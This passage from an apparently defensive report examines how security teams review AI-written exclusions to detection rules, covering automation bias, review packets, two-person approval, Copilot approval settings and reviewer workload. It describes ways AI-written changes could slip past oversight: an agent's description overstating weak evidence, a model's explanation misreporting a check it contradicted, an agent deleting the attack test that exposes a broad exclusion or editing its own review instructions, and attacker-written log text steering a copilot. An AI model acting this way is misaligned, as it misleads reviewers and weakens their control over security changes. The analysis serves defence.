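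*More Code, Less Reuse* (Huang, Chen and colleagues, 2026) studied pull requests from popular Python projects. For 617 pull requests to one project, it measured how closely the new functions resembled existing ones. The average of each pull request's highest similarity score was 0.2867 for AI agents and 0.1532 for people, so the agents were more likely to recreate something that already existed. A reviewer who reads only the diff can easily miss this, just as they can miss a second rule with the same exclusion.

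The researchers then used a language classifier to score the emotional tone of reviewers' comments on a larger set of 3,858 pull requests. Comments on AI-written changes were more often neutral, joyful or sad, and comments on human-written ones more often showed anger, disgust, fear or surprise. Huang and colleagues suggest that plausible-looking code may make reviewers less vigilant. That is possible, but they didn't measure how many faults reviewers missed, and people may be less inclined to get angry with a program. GitHub's *Agent pull requests are everywhere. Here’s how to review them* cites the paper as showing that reviewers "feel better about approving" AI-written code, but the study didn't measure that.

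In *The effect of complexity and provenance on code review decisions*, Singh, Sovrano and colleagues (2026) asked 385 participants to review a set of changes and accept or reject a suggested revision. Some saw simple code and others complex code, and the suggestion was labeled as coming from either a human or an AI. Participants accepted wrong suggestions more often when the code was complex. The label had no statistically supported effect.

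An exclusion can be a one-line diff to a complicated rule. The rule that gained `taskhostw.exe` has a list of 24 access codes and seven filter blocks. To understand the new line, a reviewer has to work out how it combines with all of them.

In a smaller laboratory study by Tang and colleagues, 28 students repaired short pieces of code. *Engineering Reliable Coding Agents* (2026) reports that the students who were told the code came from an AI system searched and checked more, and their mental workload rose. Singh's participants, by contrast, only had to accept or reject a suggestion. An "AI-written" label is easy to add and worth having, but it is unlikely to be enough when approval takes one click.

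AI help can change what a reviewer notices. For *Deep Learning-based Code Reviews* (2024), 29 professional developers reviewed programs with and without an automatically generated review. *(When) Should a Software Factory be Lights-off?* (2026) summarises what appears to be the same experiment. The generated reviews redirected developers' attention and helped them find more minor problems, but didn't increase the number of serious problems they found, save them time or make them more confident. Models have improved a lot since then, but a reviewer's attention is still limited, and ten small remarks about a rule's formatting could draw it away from the filter.

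None of these experiments tested changes written to deceive the reviewer, and a person who overlooks an honest mistake in a plausible change could also overlook a deliberate one.

### Automation bias

Automation bias is the tendency to accept a machine's suggestion without checking it enough. *Trusting the Tool* (2026) distinguishes two kinds of error that result. People may follow wrong advice, for example by approving the filename filter because the agent recommends it. They may also miss a problem the machine didn't report, such as the laptop's alert if the agent's summary leaves it out.

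The *International AI Safety Report 2026* describes a randomised experiment in which 2,784 participants checked AI suggestions while labelling data. They were less likely to correct a wrong suggestion if correcting it took extra work, or if they had a favourable view of AI. Effort may affect reviewers of exclusions in the same way. They can approve the filename filter with a click, but to correct it they must find the program's full path, check which fields the log source supplies and run the tests again.

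Task difficulty may also matter. Help Net Security's *LLMs can boost cybersecurity decisions, but not for everyone* (2025) reports a study in which people with a language model did better at routine security tasks, such as spotting phishing emails. On harder tasks, such as matching defences to complex threats, they sometimes followed wrong suggestions. Deciding whether an intruder could use an exclusion is probably closer to the harder tasks.

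In *From Chasing Ghosts to Missed Attacks* (2026), security operations practitioners ranked over-reliance on language models as a greater risk than invented facts. Many were still keen to adopt the models, citing competitive pressure. The paper proposes an experiment in which senior and junior analysts would triage alerts under time pressure, with and without a model. The researchers would vary the reasoning, citations and confidence scores that the model showed. The results could help a team decide what to show reviewers.

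Professionals may be less prone to automation bias than the general results suggest. *Survey for Categorising Explainable AI Studies Using Data Analysis Task Frameworks* (2025) found nine studies with evidence of automation bias and four without. Five of the nine used paid online participants who had no stake in their tasks, such as predicting whether a criminal would reoffend. All four studies that found no bias had experts doing tasks from their own field. An analyst reviewing an exclusion for their own network has expertise and a reason to care, so the bias may be weaker. But a detection engineer isn't necessarily an expert on backup software, and may have to approve twenty such changes in a morning.

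### When a good explanation stands in for evidence

Suppose the agent's pull request for the filename filter contains this description:

> This exclusion covers the scheduled backup job. Over 30 days, analysts reviewed 1,201 matching alerts and confirmed that all were benign. The parent process is a known backup agent. The rule still detects encoded PowerShell from all other sources.

The agent's description makes weak evidence sound like the result of several checks, even if the agent invented nothing. "Reviewed" and "confirmed" may include closures that took one click after the copilot had already given its verdict. "Known backup agent" means only that the filename matched. "All other sources" means programs with a different filename, so it excludes any attacker who uses the backup agent's filename. A busy reviewer may approve the filter based on this description without checking the filter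 itself.

People write misleading justifications too, as the comment about Defender's scheduled tasks showed, but a human author can usually say what they actually looked at. *Trust-Calibrated Code Review* (Heander, Sergeyuk and colleagues, 2026) points out that a reviewer can't question a language model about its intentions in the same way, and that the model's account of its own reasoning may be made up.

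A model's explanation can contradict its evidence. *When AI Investigators Cannot Trust Their Tools* (2026) reports an experiment in which language models classified network traffic using the output of several analysis tools. The researchers corrupted some of that output, but also gave the models a separate check that compared the traffic with its nearest known examples. In 307 cases, the most elaborate version of the system adopted the corrupted answer even though the check pointed to the right one. In 88 per cent of those cases, the model's explanation cited the check as support for the wrong answer. In one, the model wrote that the check favoured harmless traffic when it favoured a denial-of-service attack. A fixed rule that used the same check result never made this mistake.

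A reviewer who saw only the explanation would have believed that an independent check had passed. For exclusions, the pipeline should therefore print test results directly in the pull request instead of having the agent paraphrase them. If the backtest found an alert from a downloads folder, that alert should appear in the results whether or not the agent rates it as important.

Asking the AI for a better explanation may not help. *Trusting the Tool* notes that explanations can increase over-reliance, but reduce it when checking the AI's answer is easy compared with doing the task alone. *A Sociotechnical, Practitioner-Centered Approach to Technology Adoption in Cybersecurity Operations* (2026) cites a study of an explainable-AI tool that security analysts rarely used and that didn't improve their accuracy. A reviewer needs a quick way to check the explanation, for example a link from "1,201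 matching alerts" to a list that groups them by computer and folder.

GitHub recommends asking for a test that fails on the old version of the code, which shows that the change fixes a real problem. An exclusion needs two tests. A genuine record from the backup tool should raise an alert before the change but not after, and an attack record that resembles it should raise an alert both times. GitHub also treats any weakening of the automated checks as a reason to block a pull request. For detection rules, this would include a pull request in which an agent adds an exclusion and edits or deletes the attack record that would have shown the exclusion was too broad.

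### A review packet

A team can arrange the evidence so that checking it is easier than taking it on trust. The packet below does this by showing the reviewer the alerts first and the AI's reasoning last.

1. **The raw alerts.** The reviewer sees the filter and some of the alerts it would remove, with their original fields but without closing notes or AI summaries. A random sample won't do. If the reviewer looks at 20 of the 1,201 alerts, the chance of seeing the one from the laptop is under 2 per cent. The pipeline should instead show one alert from each group in the backtest report, which makes the laptop's alert one of only two.
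2. **The narrowest alternative.** The pipeline shows the proposed filter beside the tightest one that removes nearly as much noise. Here that is the strict filter. The reviewer now has to justify the extra breadth, and accepting the better version takes no more effort than accepting the worse one.
3. **The reviewer's own judgement.** Before reading anything the agent wrote, the reviewer writes down what the activity is, where it should be allowed and who could imitate it. "Looks fine" is not an answer to any of these.
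4. **The AI's reasoning and the strongest case against the change.** The packet then shows why the agent proposed the filter, together with the best argument for rejecting it. For the filename filter, the argument is that anyone on any laptop can use the name, and that one of the excluded alerts came from exactly such a program.
5. **The decision.** The reviewer approves, amends or refuses the change, and notes whether the AI's reasoning changed their mind.

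The order is hard to keep on an ordinary pull request page because the author's description appears at the top. The agent could instead save its reasoning somewhere the reviewer doesn't normally open, and the pipeline could post it as a comment once the reviewer has submitted the answers to step 3.

The evidence for these elements varies a lot:

| Element | Evidence so far |
|---|---|
| Own judgement first | Tested in other settings: *Trusting the Tool* cites research in which deciding before seeing the AI's recommendation reduced over-reliance |
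| Raw alerts | Indirect: explanations help more when people can easily check them |
| Narrowest alternative | A proposal, though people already make such changes by hand |
| Strongest case against | A proposal for human reviewers: a challenging agent improved AI triage verdicts in one test |

Dhananjeyan and Kumaran found a SigmaHQ revision in which a maintainer narrowed five exclusions based on bare filenames, including `chrome.exe` and `firefox.exe`, by replacing three with full paths and dropping the other two. The process did not require this. With the packet, reviewers would routinely compare proposed exclusions with narrower alternatives.

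Reviewers should see AI-written objections to a change only after recording their own view. Tsegai and colleagues reduced missed attacks by having one AI agent challenge another's verdicts, but no person read the challenges. Objections that an AI system writes for a human reviewer could also steer the reviewer's attention, as the generated code reviews did. A fixed script can produce the most important objections by checking who could satisfy the filter and which test records it silences, and AI-written objections are a useful addition.

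Other proposals for reviewing AI-written changes would give the reviewer more guidance at the start. *Rethinking Code Review in the Age of AI* (Kamalı, Haratian and colleagues, 2026) describes five stages, from creating a pull request to looking back on it after review, in which specialised AI agents pass context along and people decide at certain gates. This could save a reviewer from searching for the case behind an exclusion, but it could also carry the first agent's mistaken conclusion through every later stage. Kamalı and colleagues list automation bias among the problems still to solve, and they haven't tested their framework.

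Heander and colleagues built a prototype with software developers. It has an overview, a view of each file and a view of each piece of code, with risk markings. Of the 43 practitioners who rated an animated demonstration, 63 per cent expected the prototype to reduce their review effort. The practitioners didn't use it to look for faults, so the study can't show whether it would help them find any.

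Reviewing the full packet takes longer than reading a diff, so a team might require it only for exclusions whose conditions an ordinary user could meet or that affect the only rule for a technique. *Who Pays the Review Cost?* (2026), whose data include answers from 239 practitioners, reports that reviewers proposed matching evidence requirements to risk, among other safeguards.

Knowledge edits need a slightly different packet because there is no filter to compare. The pipeline can show alerts that would load the new note, and the reviewer can record the right verdict for each before seeing the copilot's verdict with the note in place. If the note contains the sentence "Encoded PowerShell from the backup tool is expected", a reviewer who has just marked the laptop alert as suspicious would then see the copilot close it.

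A team could also test the packet on past exclusions now known to be good or bad, giving some reviewers the packet and others an ordinary pull request. If reviewers catch half of the bad exclusions without the packet and three-quarters with it, the team would need nearly 60 reviews of bad exclusions in each group to have an 80 per cent chance of detecting the difference at the usual 5 per cent significance level. Few security teams have that many known mistakes, so teams would have to pool theirs or write realistic ones for the test.

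## Two-person rules when an AI system wrote the change

Even with a good review packet, a reviewer can make a mistake or be working for an intruder. A two-person rule guards against this by requiring two different authorised people to agree to a change before it takes effect. The rule was designed for changes that people write. When a copilot writes the change, a team has to work out who the two people are, and under some common settings only one person has to agree.

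### What the second person is for

The second person may catch an honest mistake, such as a bare filename where a full path belongs, or a careless approval. The two-person rule also makes deliberate harm harder. An administrator who is stealing data, or an intruder who has taken over the administrator's account, could otherwise exempt their own tools from every detection rule. The two-person rule means they also need a second account or have to deceive a second person.

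The second person can be deceived. In the "hypocrite commits" incident, a researcher tried to plant vulnerabilities in the Linux kernel by submitting patches that looked helpful. According to Kali Linux Tutorials' *SLSA*, two-person review caught most of them but not all. Those patches were written by people, and the kernel's reviewers specialize in the code they review.

### What the standards require

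The US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) calls this dual authorisation in SP 800-53, its catalogue of security controls. Control CM-5(4), reproduced in myctrl.tools' *CM-5(4) Dual Authorization*, requires organisations to "enforce dual authorization for implementing changes to" whichever system components and information they choose. Both people must be qualified and accountable for the change. NIST suggests rotating the duty to other people to reduce the risk of collusion.

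A related control, AC-3(2), covers privileged commands and other actions that the organisation chooses. myctrl.tools' *AC-3(2) Dual Authorization* gives insider threats as the reason for it. The control suits an agent that writes suppressions directly into a live platform, because the team could require two people to authorise the agent's task. The text of both controls is from Revision 5 of the catalogue. NIST's *Security and Privacy Controls for Information Systems and Organizations* (2020) lists the changes in the August 2025 minor release, which include neither control.

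The closest parallel to a two-person rule for suppressions is a control on audit records. Tenable's *DUAL AUTHORIZATION* reproduces an older wording of the control, which requires two people to authorise moving or deleting audit information that the organisation selects. A suppression leaves the log records in place but hides the alerts they would have raised from analysts. A team that requires two people to approve deleting a log therefore has a similar reason to require two people to approve suppressing its alerts.

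CM-5(4) doesn't fit AI-written suppressions perfectly. The two people check that changes are "correct implementations of approved changes", so somebody has already approved the change. In the backup-tool example, nobody has approved the suppression before the agent opens its pull request, so the reviewers have to judge both whether to silence the alerts and whether the filter does it properly.

SLSA (Supply-chain Levels for Software Artifacts), a framework for protecting software from tampering, has a more specific rule for repositories. At the highest level of its source track, changes to protected branches "MUST be agreed to by two or more trusted persons prior to submission", according to SLSA's *Source*. They can be the uploader and a separate reviewer, or two different reviewers. SLSA defines a trusted person as a human, so an AI system can't count as one of the two.

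SLSA lets an organisation grant a standing exception to a "trusted robot", such as Dependabot, which proposes updates to a project's outside software. The exception requires that no single person can influence the robot's identity or code. A copilot might technically qualify, since its code may be well protected. But its output also depends on analysts' comments and on log text that an intruder can write, so one person could steer its proposals without touching its code. A team shouldn't use this exception for suppressions.

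### How a repository enforces the rule

The main branch must accept changes only through approved pull requests, and the author's own approval must not count. Important files also need designated owners. GitHub's required reviewer rule, generally available since February 2026, lets administrators require a set number of approvals from named teams for chosen files and folders (GitHub, *Required reviewer rule is now generally available*, 2026).

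The setting also accepts patterns that exempt files. If a team exempts a folder of rules for development systems, and those rules run on the live SIEM, an agent can add an exclusion there without any designated owner seeing it. The copilot's notes also need designated owners.

Both people have to approve the same version. Suppose an engineer approves the strict backup-tool filter. A second reviewer asks the agent to simplify it, and the agent deletes the `HostGroup` line in a new commit. If the first approval still stands, the second reviewer can merge a much broader filter that only one person has read. SLSA therefore requires review of the final revision, and a team should set its repository to cancel approvals when new commits arrive. A reviewer who edits the filter directly becomes one of its authors, so somebody else has to approve the result.

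An administrator may be able to switch off all these settings, merge a change and switch them back on. Under SLSA, this lapse breaks the continuity of the control, and the organisation has to re-establish it from a new revision. The team can protect that continuity by requiring a second person to approve changes to the repository's settings and by sending an alert whenever someone relaxes them.

### Who the two people are

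Three kinds of approver are likely when an agent has written an exclusion.

As a reviewer, the analyst whose feedback prompted the change knows the case best, but the exclusion came from their own judgement. The analyst who closed the alert from the intruder's laptop as backup activity would probably approve the filename filter for the same reason. A dishonest analyst could write a misleading comment, wait for the agent to turn it into a pull request, and then approve the request. The history would show an AI author and a human reviewer, although one person had controlled both the proposal and the approval.

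Approval by an uninvolved engineer is much better, because nobody controls both the proposal and the approval. But the engineer may still be the only person who has agreed to the filter, since the analyst agreed only that certain alerts were harmless, not that future ones should be hidden. The simplest solution is for the analyst to read the finished filter and sign it as its author before the engineer reviews it. This adds one short reading by someone who already knows the case.

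If a second AI system approves the change, no person may have read it. An AI system can't be accountable for the result in the sense NIST intends, and an outsider who can influence the text both systems read could get a suppression through without deceiving any person.

| Who approves | People who have agreed to the exact filter | What could defeat the review |
|---|---|---|
| Prompting analyst | One | One dishonest or mistaken analyst |
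| Uninvolved engineer | One, or two if the analyst signs as author | The engineer's mistake, if the analyst hasn't signed |
| Second AI system | None, unless someone reads it before merging | Misleading text that both systems read |

GitHub partly enforces the distinction between the first two. If a repository requires approvals, an approval from the person who asked Copilot's coding agent for the pull request doesn't count, so another reviewer has to approve it, according to GitHub's *Review output from Copilot*. Microsoft's *Assigning, tracking, and troubleshooting Copilot Cloud Agent tasks* says the purpose is an independent review before the merge.

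This rule depends on GitHub having a record of who requested the change. The published rule-tuning agent described earlier finds analysts' comments by itself, so the analyst whose comment led to a change never makes a request. That analyst could therefore give the approval that lets the change through. An agent that runs on a weekly schedule has no requester either, and in a repository that requires one approval, its suppressions would need only one person's approval. The team can close this gap with a required check that compares the `prompted_by` field in the change record with the list of approvers and fails if the same person appears in both.

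GitHub also used to exclude AI reviews from the required approvals. Since 1 September 2026, administrators have been able to let Copilot submit approvals that count. By default, it still leaves only a comment, which doesn't count. GitHub's *Copilot code review can now approve pull requests* (2026) describes the feature as a public preview. Administrators can limit it to certain file paths, and a new commit cancels Copilot's approval as it would a person's.

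A few days earlier, GitHub (2026) had announced that Copilot could automatically give full reviews to pull requests written by its own coding agent. GitHub's documentation says that a Copilot approval satisfies the requirement "the same way a teammate's approval would", and mentions no exception for pull requests that Copilot wrote. A security team that uses Copilot approvals elsewhere should therefore leave its rules, exclusions, test records and copilot notes off the list of permitted paths. It should also make a harmless test change to check how the repository behaves.

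### The arithmetic of independence

A second reviewer helps only by catching what the first one misses. Suppose each reviewer misses a harmful change with probability *m*. If their mistakes have nothing to do with each other, both miss it with probability *m*². Usually, though, a change that fools one reviewer is more likely to fool the other. The correlation *r* measures this, from 0 for unrelated mistakes to 1 for identical ones. The probability that both miss the change is:

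*m*² + *r* × *m* × (1 − *m*)

The second term is the covariance of the two reviewers' misses. Each reviewer either misses the change or doesn't, so the variance for each is *m*(1 − *m*), and multiplying by *r* gives the covariance. With *m* at 0.4, an illustrative value, the results are:

| Correlation *r* | Both miss | Share of the first reviewer's misses that the second catches |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.16 | 60% |
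| 0.5 | 0.28 | 30% |
| 1 | 0.40 | 0% |

The last column is (1 − *m*) × (1 − *r*), so the value of the second reviewer falls in proportion to *r*. Correlation increases the share of harmful changes that both reviewers miss by an even larger factor when the reviewers are good. If each misses one harmful change in ten, both miss 1 per cent of harmful changes when *r* is 0 and 5.5 per cent when *r* is 0.5.

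The formula assumes that both reviewers are honest. If one is malicious, that person approves the harmful change every time, so the chance that it gets through is the other reviewer's *m*, the same as with a single honest reviewer.

A team can estimate *r* by giving two reviewers the same set of planted bad exclusions. Suppose each reviewer misses 8 of 20, including 6 that both miss. Then *m* is 0.4 and both miss 0.3 of the set, so *r* is (0.3 − 0.16) / 0.24, or about 0.58. Twenty cases give only a rough estimate, but it should be enough to show whether the second reviewer catches many of the bad exclusions that the first one misses.

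### What makes reviewers miss the same things

If both reviewers start from the agent's summary, which says analysts "confirmed" 1,201 benign alerts, both are likely to accept the same misleading claim. The second reviewer also sees that a colleague has already approved the change, which makes them less likely to look closely. Each reviewer should write down a judgement before seeing the other's.

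If a case was closed by mistake, two careful reviewers who work from the same closed cases will both repeat the mistake. One of them can guard against this by consulting another source, such as the backup administrator or the list of computers where the company has installed the program. Having one reviewer check the filter and the other check the environment would defeat the two-person rule, because only one person would check each part.

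A model that wrote a filter assuming that anything called `backupagent.exe` is the backup tool may well make the same assumption when it reviews the filter. According to *GitHub Doubles Down on Agentic Workflows*, Copilot's coding agent already runs Copilot code review on its own work before it opens a pull request, so a later Copilot approval partly repeats a check that the change has already passed.

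Copilot's author and reviewer roles can share tools and data as well as a model. According to GitHub's documentation, one set of repository settings determines which outside tools and data sources both roles can use. On some plans, the reviewer can also use details that Copilot has stored about the repository, so a wrong note about the backup tool could affect later reviews. The reviewer reads its instructions from the branch that contains the proposed change, not from the main branch. This makes it easy to test new instructions, but an agent's pull request could add an exclusion and also edit the instructions for reviewing it. The instruction files therefore need designated human owners as well.

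Copilot code review also skips certain files, including log files. If a team stores its attack records as log files, Copilot would not review a change that deleted the record showing that an exclusion was too broad.

These are reasons to expect a high *r*, but they aren't measurements of it. An AI reviewer may also miss fewer harmful changes than a person. If its miss rate were 0.2 and a person's were 0.4, with a correlation of 0.5, both would miss about 18 per cent of harmful changes, compared with 28 per cent for two people with the same correlation. (With different miss rates, the formula becomes *m*₁*m*₂ + *r*√(*m*₁(1 − *m*₁)*m*₂(1 − *m*₂)).) AI reviewers also have an advantage in searching. Copilot analyses the whole repository, so it might notice that a second PowerShell rule already exempts the same filename.

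An AI review is therefore worth having as an extra check. The argument against counting it as one of the two approvals is that the rule also guards against deception, and an attacker would then have to mislead only systems that read attacker-written text. GitHub advises supplementing Copilot's feedback with a human review. A different vendor's model would probably lower *r*, especially if it received the raw log records without the first agent's summary, but it still couldn't take responsibility for the change.

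The order of the human and AI reviews also matters. GitHub's guide to reviewing agents' pull requests recommends having Copilot review first, as "a prerequisite, not a replacement", so that people don't waste time on mechanical errors. But Bauer (2025), in *The executive's guide*, another GitHub publication, warns that people can mistake an AI review with few comments for a full validation. A person who reads the AI review first is less independent of it. For exclusions, the team can let the AI reviewer report syntax and formatting errors immediately but hold back its opinion on safety, as with the AI-written objections in the review packet.

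### Emergency changes

Sometimes one person has to act at once, as in the 3 a.m. flood of alerts described earlier. NIST has tightened its position on such cases. Under the Revision 4 text of AC-3(2), which Tenable's *AC 3(2)* reproduces, organisations did not require dual authorisation when public and environmental safety needed an immediate response. Revision 5 says only that organisations consider the risk of using it in those situations. Neither text was written for noisy alert queues, but the newer approach suits them better because someone has to justify the exception.

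A team can allow the short-lived console exclusion suggested earlier and add a mandatory review:

1. The analyst on duty activates the exclusion, which covers one rule and only the affected computers. A copilot may draft it.
2. The platform ends the exclusion automatically after, say, eight hours.
3. The system immediately opens a review task for someone who wasn't on duty.
4. A scheduled search keeps a list of the records that the exclusion hides.
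5. The reviewer goes through that list the next day.

The same person must not be able to renew the exclusion alone. Otherwise, one person could make an eight-hour exclusion permanent by renewing it three times a day. The later review has to happen even if the exclusion has ended and the queue is quiet, because an intruder may have caused the flood of alerts to get the rule silenced.

The greater long-term risk is that people start using the emergency route because it is faster. GitHub has set a precedent with its coding agent. By default, automated workflows don't run on the agent's changes until a person allows them, because those workflows may have access to passwords and other secrets. GitHub's *Optionally skip approval for Copilot coding agent Actions workflows* (2026) announced a setting that lets administrators remove this step, since it slows the agent's work. That may be reasonable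 for some repositories, but in a detection repository the same workflows may hold the credentials that install rules on the SIEM.

The time limit controls much of the damage. If a team makes two emergency exclusions a week, each lasting eight hours and not overlapping, a suppression that only one person has approved is active for about 10 per cent of the week. If each lasts three days, the figure is 86 per cent. The team should track how many suppressions are approved this way, how many of those people try to renew, and how many are later reviewed on time. If more suppressions are being approved this way, ordinary review may be too slow.

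### Two approvals for everything, or only for risky changes

The best argument for requiring two approvals on every suppression is that nobody can reliably tell in advance which ones are dangerous. Even the size of a change is a poor guide, as the `taskhostw.exe` exemption showed. If some kinds of change need less review, an agent that learns from rejected pull requests may learn to make its changes look like those kinds, and a dishonest analyst may do the same. A uniform rule avoids disputes over which changes qualify for less review. SLSA takes this approach by covering all changes to a protected branch.

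The argument against a second approval is partly that it takes reviewers' time, and partly that each reviewer may be less careful because the other will look too. Suppose one careful reviewer misses 40 per cent of harmful changes, and two hurried reviewers each miss 60 per cent, with a correlation of 0.5 between their misses. The pair then misses 0.36 + 0.12, or 48 per cent. At that correlation, two reviewers do worse than the one careful reviewer if each misses more than about 52 per cent.

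Several standards reserve the two-person rule for important changes. The Art of Service's *NIST SP 800-172 3.1.1e* reproduces a requirement for dual authorisation of "critical or sensitive" operations, and STIG Viewer's *Dual Authorization for Change* describes a two-person rule for changes to critical systems. Neither settles which suppressions qualify.

The better policy is to make two approvals the default and let a suppression earn a single one. A fixed script, not the agent, would check that an exclusion:

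- names a complete path that ordinary users can't write to
- covers a named group of computers
- has an expiry date
- leaves other rules in place for the same technique
- passes the attack tests built from its own conditions

If the script can't determine any of these, the exclusion needs two approvals. Free-text notes for a copilot would always need two, because a script can't work out what they cover. When one approval is enough, it must still come from someone other than the analyst who prompted the AI system.

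The strict backup-tool filter could qualify for one approval if another rule covers the same technique, while the filename filter would need two. Many exclusions in the usual human style would also need two, since most of the SigmaHQ path exclusions that Dhananjeyan and Kumaran classified would fail the first condition. This would save little review time at first, but an agent can supply a full path and a group of computers more easily than a second engineer can find time for a review.

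The team should still send a random sample of the single-approval changes to a second reviewer who doesn't know the first one's decision. If the second reviewer regularly finds harmful exclusions, the criteria for single approval are too loose.

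## Review capacity against the volume of AI proposals

Auditing single-approval changes takes reviewers' time, as do the tests, packets and second approvals described in earlier sections. Reviewer capacity grows slowly, while a copilot can draft an exclusion in minutes.

Nobody appears to have published a count of the suppressions that AI systems propose. The nearest evidence comes from ordinary software, where AI systems already write much of the code, and from alerts that AI tools set off. A team can get its own count by running the exclusion test on its pull requests and recording which ones an AI system wrote.

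### What happened to review in ordinary software

*AI Writes Faster Than Humans Can Review* (He, Agarwal and colleagues, 2026) followed 802 developers at one software company from January 2024 to April 2026. In June 2025 the company's chief technology officer set a goal of doubling merged pull requests per engineer with the help of AI. The company reached that goal in the tenth month.

| Measure | Before | End of the study |
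|---|---|---|
| Pull requests per active developer per month | 21.2 | 44.3 (2.09 times) |
| Total pull requests | 1 | 3.1 times |
| Developers acting as reviewers | 1 | 1.5 times |
| Pull requests that a person reviewed | 89% | 68% |
| Pull requests on which a reviewer wrote a comment | 39% | 21% |
| Pull requests that an AI system reviewed | 19% | 84% |

The load per reviewer doubled, but the median reviewer still commented on only about three pull requests a month. The number they approved without comment roughly doubled. Pull requests with written comments also took longer to merge. Before the rise, one in ten took more than about 63 hours from first comment to merge, compared with about 73 hours in 2026. Late in the study, the company began to approve some pull requests automatically after an AI review.

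Merge and revert rates stayed roughly flat, and developers were no more likely to open a bug fix than a new feature after merging an AI-written change. He and colleagues read this as evidence against a sudden drop in quality, but warn that such measures miss many defects. For exclusions, a flat revert rate would be even weaker evidence of quality, because developers revert code when they notice that something broke, and a bad exclusion causes no visible failure. A team could merge dozens of bad exclusions without reverting any.

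The company paid for AI tools without limits and had many new repositories, so He and colleagues treat its gains as an upper bound. Software changes are also much longer than exclusions (the median AI-written pull request changed 66 lines), so the minutes per review don't apply to exclusions, though the pressure on reviewers probably does.

AI-written changes are not necessarily quicker to review. At this company they took about 20 per cent longer from first human review to merge than other changes of similar size by the same author. *Who Pays the Review Cost?* cites a study of 278,790 review conversations in which people went through 11.8 per cent more rounds of review on AI-written code. He et al. found no difference in the number of rounds, so the extra work may take different forms in different places.

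The evidence from public repositories is less clear. *These Aren't the Reviews You're Looking For* (Duma, Wróblewski and colleagues, 2026) examined 33,596 pull requests that AI agents had opened in popular GitHub projects. About 61 per cent had no recorded review, and only 16 per cent showed any sign of a person taking part. But many of these projects may review few pull requests of any kind. In projects with pull requests from both agents and people, 28.9 per cent of the agents' pull requests had no recorded review, compared with 34.5 per cent of people's. People took part in about 30 per cent of both.

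In these mixed projects, about a quarter of human comments on the agents' pull requests were instructions to an AI system, such as a request to fix a failed check, compared with under 2 per cent on human-written pull requests. Duma and colleagues counted a silent approval as no review because their data didn't separate the two. A security team can avoid this problem by requiring reviewers to record a reason, as in the review packet.

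*Comprehension Audits to Mitigate Risks from Automated AI Research* (2026) found that, in AI research projects on GitHub, people other than the author reviewed about 80 per cent of pull requests with no sign of AI use. The rate for AI-written ones was typically 8.1 points lower, but this gap disappeared after weighting by contributor, so it may reflect who uses AI more than how reviewers treat it. The rate fell below 30 per cent for contributors the paper calls fleet operators, a name that suggests people who run many agents at once. Their rate was only about 50 per cent in early 2024, before these tools were in use, so part of the difference predates the agents.

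*On Autopilot?* (2026) reports a more worrying finding for detection teams. Of the open-source pull requests that a person wrote with an AI system, 67.5 per cent came from people who did not own the code they were changing. Changes by people with little ownership went through faster and with less scrutiny than those by core members. An analyst who asks a copilot to suppress alerts from somebody else's rule is in the same position. A repository that requires approval from the rule's owner prevents such changes from going through with little scrutiny, if the owner has time to review them.

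### AI tools as a source of new alerts

AI systems also create some of the noise that other AI systems then propose to suppress. A coding agent on a developer's computer opens command shells, reads stored credentials and downloads packages, much as an intruder would. Fishbein (2026) reports in *When the Whole Company Adopts AI* that about 73,000 (0.43 per cent) of the 16.9 million alerts handled by Intezer, which sells automated alert triage, came from the use of AI tools. The monthly number of these alerts rose by 685 per cent between February and June 2026.

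Fishbein classifies 94.1 per cent of these alerts as noise, 5.8 per cent as genuine risks and 0.02 per cent as real attacks. In the noisiest rules, 77 to 99 per cent of the alerts were benign. She advises security teams to start by tuning the old rules that fire on routine agent work. Following that advice would produce a stream of proposed exclusions. The figures depend on Intezer's own classification, and the company benefits from the conclusion that people have too many alerts to handle.

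The number of proposals need not grow as fast as the number of alerts, because one exclusion can remove thousands of alerts. At one customer, a single rule about the Windows program `Expand.exe` accounted for 55 per cent of the AI-related alerts with a "critical" verdict. The number of proposals depends more on how many different programs trigger how many different rules.

These exclusions are also hard to write well. The genuine installer for Anthropic's Claude desktop program set off rules with names such as "Ransomware Operations detected" and "Encoded PowerShell Download and Run". In Fishbein's log extract, the installer runs from the user's downloads folder and its updater, `Update.exe`, runs from another folder the user can write to. An exclusion for either path, even the full path, would also cover a malicious program saved there under the same name. A condition on the program's code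 signature would be safer, if the log source records it.

An exclusion for a whole coding agent could hide real danger too. Many users run these agents with an option that stops them asking for permission. According to Fishbein, such runs are the largest source of false positives and also the main genuine risk in the data. In one case, the Cursor code editor dumped process memory with a technique that attackers use to steal credentials, apparently while trying to fix a problem. Of the 73,000 alerts, about 4,200 were genuine risks of some kind, so a reviewer who approves "ignore the coding agent" will be wrong about roughly one alert in seventeen.

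### A worked example of the queue

Suppose a team has two reviewers who each set aside an hour a day for proposed suppressions. If a review takes 15 minutes and each proposal needs one approval, they can handle eight proposals a day. People used to propose four a day, but after the team introduces copilots, proposals rise to 20 a day.

The reviewers can keep to 15 minutes, in which case the backlog grows by 12 a day. Or they can clear the queue by spending six minutes on each. Assume that 1 per cent of proposals are harmful and that a reviewer catches 60 per cent of these in 15 minutes but only 30 per cent in six. (All these figures are invented.) Over 250 working days, the results are:

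| Proposals a day | Minutes per review | Harmful proposals reviewed | Harmful changes merged | Backlog at the end |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | 15 | 10 | 4 | 0 |
| 20 | 6 | 50 | 35 | 0 |
| 20, of which 8 get a review | 15 | 20 | 8 | 3,000 |

Harmful merges rise from 4 to 35 partly because there are five times as many proposals, which would produce 20 even if reviewers stayed equally careful. Shorter reviews multiply that by 1.75. Changing the assumed 1 per cent changes both totals in proportion, so their ratio depends only on the volume and the catch rates.

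Keeping reviews long leads to far fewer harmful merges, but the backlog of 3,000 proposals would take 375 working days to clear. Meanwhile, analysts would keep handling the noise those proposals were meant to remove. The evidence would also go stale, so the pipeline would have to rerun each backtest before review.

Proposals can be delayed even when reviewers can handle the average volume, because proposals arrive unevenly and some take longer to review than others. In the standard model of two reviewers sharing one queue, with random arrivals and review times, a proposal spends about a third of a working day in the queue and under review when four arrive a day. At seven a day it spends about one day, and at 7.6 about two and a half. A team that wants prompt reviews therefore needs spare capacity.

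Requiring two approvals halves review capacity. Each proposal then takes 30 minutes of reviewer time in total, so even the original four a day fill the two hours available. At 20 a day, each reviewer would have three minutes per proposal. The experience of the company that He and colleagues studied suggests that such a team would let reviews get shorter, or let proposals bypass them, rather than let the backlog grow. This can happen without anyone deciding on it whenever people feel responsible for clearing a queue.

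### Fewer proposals

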